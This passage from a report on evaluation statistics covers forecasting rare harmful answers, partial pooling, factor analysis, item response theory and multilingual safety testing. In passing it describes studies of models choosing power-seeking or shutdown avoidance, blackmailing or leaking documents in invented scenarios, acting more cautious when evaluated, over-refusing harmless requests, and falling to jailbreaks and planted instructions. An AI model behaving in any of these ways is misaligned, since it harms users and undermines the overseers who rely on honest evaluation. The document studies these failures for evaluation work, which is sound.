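once ψ is high enough. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

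They tried it on four Anthropic models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer feel safe, and the simpler method underestimated 72% of the time, against 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

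A second experiment, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to the question of breadth. They had a model write 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its needs, covering fields such as sales and medicine and giving the model various personalities. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the likelier one. This is decent evidence that a sample of settings can reveal something about the worst setting, although a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does with real tools.

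The large batch in these experiments always came from the same source as the small one, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between test requests and real ones. If a test contains no Swahili, the highest scores contain no information about Swahili, and if it contains a little, the ten highest scores may all come from other languages. Their method also needs a quick way to recognise the behaviour. They mostly used the model's probability for a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas. In a more realistic version, they sampled at least 100 answers to each request and searched them for the keyword, but this would not work for a wrong diagnosis from a photograph of a rash, which no keyword identifies.

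Work from 2026 reduces the number of samples such estimates need or extends them to other behaviours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers much more often. It samples answers from that version and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

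*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. To calculate these probabilities, it has to specify a distribution of prompts, and the results hold for that distribution. The same applies to a clinic using any of these methods. The methods can greatly reduce the number of trials needed within one part of the range, but someone still has to decide which parts to include.

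### Sampling the parts themselves

Reviewers can apply the rule of three to parts of the range as well as to requests. Suppose a model works in a very large number of languages, and reviewers pick 20 at random and find the model acceptable in all of them. The rule gives a limit of 3/20, or 15%, and the exact limit is 14%, so up to about one language in seven may still be unacceptable. If the model works in only 100 languages, the limit falls slightly, to 12 of them. To rule out five or more unacceptable languages among the 100, the reviewers would have to pick 45 at random and find every one acceptable. They would also need enough requests in each language to tell whether it was acceptable, and they still wouldn't know which of the remaining languages were unacceptable.

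These limits hold only if the languages are drawn at random. In practice, reviewers tend to pick languages for which they already have test questions and judges, and those are mostly languages with a lot of text in the training data. Twenty clean results from languages chosen this way place no limit on failures among the other 80, and the model could fail in all of them. Raji and colleagues criticise benchmarks assembled from what was at hand, and in statistical terms their objection is that this limit is missing. Drawing 20 names from a list of 100 is easy, but finding judges for whichever languages come up may be expensive, and the limit no longer holds if a reviewer replaces Wolof with French because no Wolof speaker is available.

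### Clustered tests

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and 60 prompts in one language aren't independent evidence about languages in general. If the model has poor Swahili, many of the Swahili prompts will fail together. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if all languages have the same failure rate and 1 if each language either always passes or always fails. With m prompts in each group, N prompts in total are worth about

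N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 prompts in each of 50 languages and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so 3,000 prompts are worth about 435. If all 3,000 passed, the limit would be closer to 7 in 1,000 than to 1 in 1,000.

Adding prompts in the same 50 languages barely helps, because however many the reviewers add, the set is never worth more than 50/0.1 = 500 independent prompts. One prompt in each of 3,000 languages would be worth the full 3,000. This loss applies when the 50 languages represent a larger group. If they are all the languages the model supports, the differences between them add no uncertainty to the average, though the average can still hide poor results in one language.

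*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much clustering matters in real benchmarks. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited population of similar questions. He calculates the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move with a fresh sample, once as if all the questions were independent and once allowing for groups of related questions. The ratio between the two standard errors shows how many independent questions each benchmark is worth.

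| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error grows by a factor of | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 3.05 | 1,030 questions |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 710 questions |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 1.10 | 2,890 questions |

MGSM's 2,500 questions would count as only 250 independent ones if a model that solved a problem in one language always solved it in the other nine, and as 2,500 if success in one language were unrelated to success in another. The actual figure was about 710, so results carried over between languages to some extent for the Anthropic models that Miller used. This figure doesn't show how much the languages differ, because MGSM's questions are grouped by problem, and a model can find the same problems hard in every language and still be much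 weaker in some languages than in others.

Repeating a question also has limited benefit. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, and found that the models mostly passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. Ten such attempts predict performance on new tasks little better than one does.

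### Partial pooling and the variance between parts

So far, reviewers have had two options for a language with 60 trials. They can treat it as unrelated to the others and get a weak result, or treat all languages as identical and get a strong result that may be false. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which results from the other languages count for something, and the data determine how much. In its simplest form, the estimate for one language is

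w × (its own score) + (1 − w) × (the average over all languages)

with the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of trials in that language, σ² is the variance of a single result within a language, and τ² is the variance between the languages' true success rates. When τ² is small, w is close to 0 and the estimate moves towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. When τ² is large, w is close to 1 and the estimate relies mostly on that language's own trials.

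Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on average over many languages, but only 80% of the time in 60 trials in Swahili. The last column of the table shows how many trials in a new language, such as Swahili, the results from the other languages can replace, which is σ²/τ² = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

| Typical spread between languages (τ) | Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Estimate for Swahili | Trials the other languages replace |
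|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.004 | 88% | 224 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.03 | 84% | 35 |
| 9.5 percentage points | 0.1 | 81% | 9 |

Suppose reviewers want to know the success rate in every language as precisely as 250 separate trials would show it. A new language needs about 26 trials of its own if the spread is 2 points, and about 241 if it is 9.5 points. People who believe that behaviour is largely shared are in effect predicting a small τ², and people who expect the work of review to grow with breadth are predicting a large one. They therefore disagree about the size of τ², which may be small for languages and large for tools, or small for politeness and large for medical accuracy.

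Sixty failure-free trials in each of 50 languages put the upper limit on every language's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 if the languages are identical, and at 1 in 20 if they are unrelated. Partial pooling gives a limit between those two figures.

Other fields have long worked this way. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes defence testers who use the same kind of statistical model to separate day-to-day variation from a system's general performance, so that a few days of trials can support conclusions about other days. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when someone uses them in a further calculation, and recommends using all the available information instead. *The First Positive* gives an example with no false positives in 13,000 tests. The chance that a positive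 result is correct comes out at 1.7% if the calculation uses the upper limit for the false-positive rate, and at 100% if it uses the lower limit.

*HiBayES* is a software package and set of methods for applying partial pooling to AI evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues consider Miller's error bars a good start, but object that his methods need roughly 20 to 30 results per group, and expensive agent tests may not produce that many. They arrange results in levels, with questions inside benchmarks and benchmarks inside domains, and estimate all the levels together.

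In their first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. Their method puts overall performance midway between the two domains' scores, with wide uncertainty. The 37-point gap also shows how badly one domain's score can predict another's, although these benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject.

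Their method requires an assumption about how much domains differ. For this demonstration, they assumed a typical spread of only about 2 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. With thousands of questions, the data outweighed this assumption. With 20 questions per domain, by a rough calculation, it would have pulled the scores of 47% and 84% almost together. Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, but estimates from so few results depend heavily on the assumption. If a reviewer assumes that domains are similar and runs only a handful of tests in each, a finding that they are similar is weak evidence.

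They also propose calling two performances equivalent when the narrower range of uncertainty lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky for a new language, because ten trials produce a range so wide that it can easily contain the narrow range for English even if the model is worse in the new language. Reviewers who want to show that two languages are equivalent should first decide how large a difference they would tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out a larger one.

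NIST's 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. It compares simple averages with partial-pooling models and recommends the latter, partly because they show how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. If more evaluators reported that breakdown by language, domain and tool, much of the argument about transfer could be based on measurements of τ².

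For common failures, reviewers can measure how much success rates vary between languages with fairly few tests. With 60 trials per language and a 90% success rate, chance alone would make scores vary by about 4 percentage points between languages. If the scores in 20 randomly chosen languages vary by about that much, the languages probably differ little. If they vary by 10 points, most of the variation reflects real differences between the languages. Two or three languages are too few for this, because one unusual language would dominate the result.

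However, a small τ² does not rule out one language in which the model performs terribly. The usual methods assume that the true rates follow a bell curve around the average, so they treat an outlier as probably due to chance and pull its estimate towards the others. In the first row of the table, a true rate of 80% in Swahili would be reported as 88%. Reviewers who use partial pooling should also look at the unpooled scores and run more trials for any language whose score stands out.

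Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, 60 trials in each of 50 languages will produce about three failures in total. Reviewers can't tell from three failures whether the rate is the same in every language or ten times higher in a few, so they have to use an estimate of τ² from more common failures, such as wrong answers to factual questions. But dangerous answers may not vary between languages in the same way.

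## Subject domains and whether results in one predict another

If the Mombasa clinic's developer lets the model advise on health insurance as well as rashes, the reviewers need a new standard of correct conduct, such as a rule on when the model must send a patient to a licensed adviser. They also need a new list of the harms that bad advice could do (a patient might cancel a policy that would have paid) and test cases that would expose those harms. Finally, they need a judge who knows insurance, since their current judge is a dermatologist who doesn't know the subject.

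Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten domains. Most of the domains are kinds of harm, such as self-harm or misinformation, rather than subjects such as medicine, but the work is much the same. For each domain, Contreras wrote a policy of two or three sentences. Software from Aymara, the company where Contreras works, turned each policy into 25 prompts meant to provoke a violation, then graded the models' answers as safe or unsafe.

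The standards caused more problems than the prompts. A second AI system found that the grader had applied the policies inconsistently on 24 of the 250 prompts, and Contreras dropped them. Five of the dropped prompts asked for professional advice, including one from a user who had found a lump and wanted a diagnosis. Another of the 24 asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, which is out of copyright, so it's unclear why a model should refuse. One person then graded 226 answers without seeing the software's verdicts, and the two agreed on 93%. The software caught 91% of the unsafe answers.

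Harder test questions take far more work to write. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) report that each of the 820 reasoning problems in *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, took about 11 hours of specialist work, from first draft to final review. At that rate, 60 questions in a new domain would take about 660 hours.

Contreras ran the tests in May and June 2025. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

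| Domain | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2 | 100 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3 | 100 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100 |
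| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

The overall average of 73.2% does not show most of this variation. Based on a calculation from the published test statistics, the domain accounts for about 64% of the variation in the 200 scores, and the model for only about 15%. The ten domain averages have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With a spread that wide, the partial pooling formula implies that results from other domains can replace only about three trials in a new domain.

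Some of that spread comes from the tests themselves, because a domain's score depends on how provocative its prompts are and how strict its policy is. The privacy policy, for example, treats any imitation of a real person without consent as a violation, though Contreras accepts that developers may regard some imitations as creative or satirical. Each domain also had only 20 to 25 usable prompts, all in English, and the models are now more than a year old. The ranking of domains may have changed, but the gap of 70 points between the easiest and the hardest is too large to be due to chance.

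A model that beats its rivals in one domain does not always beat them in another. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, and also the highest privacy score, though that was only 45.5%. But Grok 3, which came thirteenth overall, scored at least 40.9% in every domain, while five of the six leading models each scored 31.8% in at least one.

### Factor analysis

To find out whether one test predicts another, researchers usually start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that beat the average in medicine also tend to beat it in law, those two columns rise and fall together. *Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved traits, called latent factors, that would produce such a pattern. With two factors, it writes a model's score on a test as

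score = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + ε

The score is measured in standard deviations above or below the average of all the models. θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels on the two factors. The *loadings* λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly the score depends on each factor, and ε is the part of the score specific to that test.

Suppose there is only one factor, with loadings of 0.9 on a medical test and 0.8 on a legal one. The two tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in legal scores, and the other 36% is unrelated to medical scores. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the factor should be 0.8 standard deviations above average on the legal test.

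If a few factors account for most of the variation, reviewers can give a new model a handful of tests, estimate its θs and predict its other scores. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried this with 60 models and 44 tests of ability. Eight factors accounted for at least 62% of the variation in every test. When they removed 30% of the models at random, or any single test, they found much the same eight factors.

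They then treated each test in turn as if it were new. They fitted the factors to the other 43 tests, used the results of 12 models on the "new" test to estimate its loadings, and predicted the scores of the remaining models. For tests that resembled others, predicted and actual scores correlated at more than 0.85. Predictions were worse for tests that resembled few others. They also took 20 models that they had left out and estimated each one's full set of scores from its results on 12 tests. This worked well for all but one, an old and unusually small model.

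The factors did not follow subject boundaries, and the collection's three tests about law fell into different groups. Contract-NLI, which is about what follows from a contract, grouped with tests on film reviews and paraphrases of news. LegalBench grouped with medical exam questions, and Legal-Support with graduate-level science. A model's score on a medical exam might therefore predict its score on a legal exam better than another legal test would. This only partly helps the sampling argument, because abilities extend across subjects but reviewers can't list them by looking at the subject headings.

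Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in collections like this often stands in for model size. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Similarly, a table that mixes small and large models will show correlations between abilities that have little else in common. The correlation may be much weaker among models of similar size, which are the ones buyers compare. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, and found that it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that doesn't separate size from ability.

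### Item response theory and ability profiles

Factor analysis, as Maimon and colleagues use it, treats each test as a single score. Item response theory (IRT) works with the individual questions. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model gets a question right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a = 2, a model one unit stronger has an 88% chance and a model one unit weaker has a 12% chance. If a = 0.5, those figures are only 62% and 38%, so the answer reveals much less about the model.

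Statisticians call the amount an answer tells them about a model its *information*, which equals a²P(1 − P). A question with a = 2 that the model has an even chance of getting right has information 4 × 0.25 = 1. One with a = 0.5 and the same chance has information 0.0625, so testers would need 16 such questions to learn as much. Questions that the model will almost certainly pass or fail provide almost no information. In an *adaptive test*, testers use these values to pick the most informative question for their current estimate of θ, update the estimate from the answer, and repeat. Two models can take entirely different questions and still get scores on the same scale.

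IRT estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of models that have already attempted it. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes ADeLe, a method that estimates difficulty without those answers. An AI model rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other features such as how common the task is on the internet. The team rated 16,000 examples from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They then gave each of 15 models a profile showing, for each scale, the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Researchers can predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the question's ratings with the model's profile.

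This method is attractive for a new domain because reviewers only have to rate the questions, and no other model needs to have answered them. According to Microsoft, the forecasts were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, including on unfamiliar tasks, and beat older methods. That accuracy is less impressive if the models usually succeed, since always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that gets 80% of questions right. Forecasts that are wrong about one time in eight are also far too imprecise for harms that must stay below one in 1,000.

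The team also found that some benchmarks test something other than what their names suggest. For instance, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge. Checking for this is useful when reviewers borrow a test from another domain. However, the scales measure what a model can do, not how it will act. A model may be able to write a statement in a politician's name, but the reviewer of a privacy policy wants to know whether it will do so.

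### Common factors in safety scores

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied both methods to how models behave. They gave eight safety benchmarks, totalling 5,255 questions, to up to 192 models, and counted the safe or truthful response as correct. A "difficult" question on a benchmark of harmful requests is therefore one that most models fail to refuse. They estimated each model's θ separately for each benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

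One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The usual statistical criteria differ on whether to stop at two or three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. A single safety score is therefore a poor summary, though eight separate scores would repeat much of the same information.

They call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give models higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and their results correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlation with the other two is about −0.7. A model that refuses more of everything will therefore look safer on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, and a plain average of the benchmarks partly cancels the two effects. When the team reversed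 the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the overall ranking became much easier to recover from a few questions.

Truthfulness is a separate factor from strictness, and the correlation between them is 0.01, so reviewers who measure only refusals learn practically nothing about whether a model is truthful. On one pair of benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests written in unusual styles tended to do worse on questions about common misconceptions, with a correlation of −0.56.

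The third factor, which the team names contextual harm, combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark about health. The evidence for this factor is weaker. The two benchmarks correlate at only 0.58, and part of that correlation may come from the grading, because they are the only two of the eight graded by searching the answers for fixed strings of text.

About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94), with 97–99% fewer questions. The error in the estimated scores was 18–34% lower than with ten random questions, but this advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the reduction is therefore possible because the benchmarks are longer than they need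 to be for ranking models, and a reviewer without IRT software could achieve most of it by choosing questions at random.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed 25-question tests, one per factor. The typical error was 4 to 7 percentage points on models left out of the calibration. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a model during training, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, which would take thousands of trials by the rule of three.

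### Agent-safety benchmarks

Results look much less consistent when models act as agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentHarm gives the agent a harmful multi-step task and scores how much of it the agent completes. Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

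The median correlation between these benchmarks was 0.22, and no factors met the standard test for being kept. Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about a common factor. With only 18 models, though, a correlation must reach about 0.47 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the data can't rule out a modest common factor either. Their early results show that correlations from a small group of models can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed worse at declining AgentHarm's tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among all 18 the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

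The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe, and resisted planted instructions in only 32% of its valid InjecAgent runs. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it fails at the tasks. R-Judge's official score has a similar flaw. A program that answered "unsafe" to everything would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Some of the disagreement between these benchmarks therefore comes from their scoring methods.

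Tests of general knowledge could not replace tests of conduct. Models with higher scores on two knowledge tests also completed more ordinary customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But in invented scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak documents, the more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. When Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, this correlation shrank to −0.16, which is too small to rely on. A model's developer mattered more than its knowledge scores. Among models with similar scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail results and more than half of the variation in resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round safety training.

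The one strong link was between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge (19 models, likely range 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm when the model acts as an agent and the jailbreak test in conversation, so the result resembles the 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Scores seem to carry over reasonably well between tests of the same behaviour, but refusal scores seem to be poor predictors of whether a model tells the truth or resists planted instructions.

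### From a shared factor to an untested domain

All these correlations describe differences between models, but a reviewer mostly wants to know how one model behaves. Suppose that pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry too. If their school doesn't teach geometry, they will all fail the geometry exam, but the best at algebra may still get the highest marks, so the correlation can persist.

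Factor analysis can't detect that all models do worse in one domain than in another, because its first step is to subtract each test's average. If three models score 95, 90 and 85 in one domain and 40, 30 and 20 in another, the correlation is perfect. To predict a score in the second domain, reviewers also need to know its average, which they can only learn by testing some models there. In the 2025 privacy results, for example, the models with the best overall averages all gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

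IRT also ignores failures that all models share. Questions on which every model gets the same result carry no information about differences between models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting anything. That is the right choice for comparing models, but if every model on the market gave out a certain dangerous recipe, the analysis would omit that question, even though it would be among the most important to a reviewer deciding on a release.

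The successful predictions of scores on "new" tests also relied on work already done on those tests. When Maimon and colleagues predicted scores on a test they had set aside, 12 models had already taken it, and somebody had written the questions, set the standard and graded the answers. The method therefore saves most of the cost of running each further model through an existing test, but none of the cost of creating a test for a new domain. This supports a moderate version of the cost argument, in which each new domain brings a large one-time cost and a small cost for each model afterwards. ADeLe can make forecasts without first testing 12 models, but it still needs questions, and somebody has to check the forecasts.

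When predicting one domain's results from another's, even a good correlation of 0.85 leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.85²), or about 53% of the spread between models. If models in a domain typically differ by 20 points, the prediction for one model will typically be off by about 10.

Models with the same scores can also fail on different questions. Of the 8,911 pairs of models in the factor analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-question test couldn't tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in each of these pairs still got different marks on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Some of this is noise. When the team asked the same model the same questions again, its marks changed on about 3% of questions in one benchmark and 25% in another. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since the team could usually identify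 a model from its pattern of answers. A factor score can therefore predict how many requests a model will mishandle much better than which ones.

Successor models add another problem, because the loadings and difficulties were estimated from older models. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to predict the scores of newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Guessing the average every time would give an error of roughly 1, so the predictions for newer models were still useful, but their error was three to four times as large. Maimon and colleagues call this a moderate increase and conclude that newer models have mostly moved within the same space of abilities. That may be true, but a reviewer who kept using the old factors would have been noticeably overconfident.

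Patel and colleagues report a more encouraging check for their benchmark. They left out each of 47 entries in turn, recalculated every question's difficulty, and recovered the missing entry's ability almost exactly. But the 47 entries came from only 22 models, many of which appeared several times with different limits on how long they could reason, so leaving out one entry usually left in others from the same model. The safety study has a similar weakness, since 36 of its 192 models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and the researchers drew their held-out models from the same mixed population. They say that the chosen questions may not stay informative for future models.

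IRT can at least flag a model that doesn't fit. If a model fails easy questions and passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable at any level of θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models that they had told to be extra cautious because the models were being evaluated. When the caution applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, the check flagged at least 90% of runs, but it also falsely flagged one ordinary model in ten. When the model was more cautious about everything, the check caught only 35% of runs, because the model looked like a stricter one. Comparing the result with the same model's earlier θ caught 84% of those runs. A new successor has no earlier θ to compare with, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour in training might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

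Two behaviours may be correlated across models only because developers who train for one also train for the other, so the correlation doesn't show that a single mechanism inside each model produces both. If a new developer trains for only one, anyone who relies on the correlation will make wrong predictions about the other.

### Tasks that combine domains

Real requests often involve several domains. A patient might ask whether her insurance covers a treatment, whether she can delay it until the policy renews, and what she will owe in tax if her employer pays. A model that answers medical, insurance and tax questions well separately could still advise her to wait when waiting is dangerous.

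The problems in the GIM benchmark each combine several demands. One is a variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits that rule out the usual solution. In another, the model is given a letter dated October 1955 and must name the building that hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, which didn't exist until 1963, so the letter is presumably a fake and the meeting probably never happened. Neither problem requires rare knowledge. The strongest entry earned full marks on only about 39% of the benchmark's problems.

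Patel and colleagues used a version of item response theory that allows partial credit and corrects for the leniency of the five AI judges, whose average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. They estimated each model's ability separately for seven categories, such as quantitative reasoning and world knowledge. Models ranked in the same order in most categories as they did overall, though there were a few specialities, such as one model's strength in spatial problems.

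Patel and colleagues attribute this result to the design of the problems rather than to a single shared ability. Nearly every problem draws on several kinds of reasoning, so a category labelled "quantitative" also tests logic and attention to instructions, and the categories could hardly produce very different rankings. The result therefore doesn't show that separate abilities rise and fall together. It does suggest that if most of a product's real requests also mix several kinds of reasoning, one overall score may predict performance on them better than separate skill scores would.

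The same model could also get very different results depending on how long it was allowed to reason. For several models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised ability by 0.6 to 0.9 units, on a scale where the whole field spans about 3. This increase is at least as large as the gap between neighbouring model families. If the clinic's developer lowers the setting to save money after the review, the reviewers' results may no longer apply, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

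GIM uses single questions in English and measures ability rather than safe conduct. It doesn't test the parts of each problem separately, so a wrong answer could come from the combination or from weakness in one part. To find interaction failures between domains, reviewers need matched questions, such as one on the treatment, one on the insurance and one that requires both. They could then count how often a model that passes the separate questions fails the joint one, as Wan and Wang did with damaged photographs and damaged text.

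## Languages

Languages ought to be the easiest kind of breadth to study, because reviewers can ask a model the same question in English and in Swahili and compare the answers, which they can't do across subjects such as medicine and tax law. If the Mombasa clinic's model handles 200 medical questions well in English, the reviewers could translate all 200, run them again, and see how much of the good behaviour transfers. Translating the questions is the easy part, though, and the comparison is less straightforward than it looks.

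### What each new language requires

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) By the earlier calculation, even if a model behaved acceptably in 20 languages drawn at random, its behaviour could be unacceptable in nearly 1,000 others.

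Few people can judge the answers. The Forum considers native fluency necessary but not sufficient in high-risk subjects, so a reviewer of a Korean test about chemical weapons needs expertise in chemistry as well as native fluency in Korean. Export-control law can reduce the number of reviewers further for tests about weapons by limiting who may read the questions.

Reviewers also have to reconsider what counts as harm. The Forum gives the example of a country without legal controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere could seriously help an attacker. It also wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what a user could find without it, which depends on what a web search in the user's language returns. Reviewers can't make that judgement about harm or take that measurement just by translating a set of questions.

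Since nobody can do all this for 7,000 languages, the Forum suggests three tiers. Developers would build a full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. More languages would get a basic version. Low-resource languages would get a safety floor and some targeted research. The brief does not specify how many languages belong in each tier or how many tests make up the floor.

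This is a sensible way to ration experts, but users in the lowest tier are protected only if good behaviour transfers from the upper tiers, or if the floor includes enough tests to detect when it doesn't. The Forum also accepts that tests against deliberate misuse need to cover more languages than ordinary use suggests, because an attacker can choose any language.

### The safety institutes' exercise in ten languages

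Before February 2025, government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union tried a small joint evaluation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The evaluation used 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The institutes translated these into nine languages besides English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages covered only part of the set. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not and labelled refusals, and then people graded the answers again.

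Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Results were worst for attempts to get past the safeguards, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

| Language | Answers on which the automatic and human graders disagreed | What the human reviewers reported |
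|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Attempts to get past one model's safeguards succeeded 64% of the time, against 26% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | More than 75% of one model's answers were in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Both models did worse than in English |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English answer was acceptable |
| French | 8.3% | The average gap with English was about 1 point |
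| Korean | 6.7% | In 98 cases the safeguards failed only in Korean, and in 29 only in English |
| Swahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points on one kind of harm |
| Malay | 5% or less | Safeguards generally held less well than in English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Neither Cantonese nor English was clearly worse |

Some differences between kinds of harm cancel out in the averages, which suggest decent transfer between languages. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to get past the safeguards. On privacy, English scored 8 points below the safest language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

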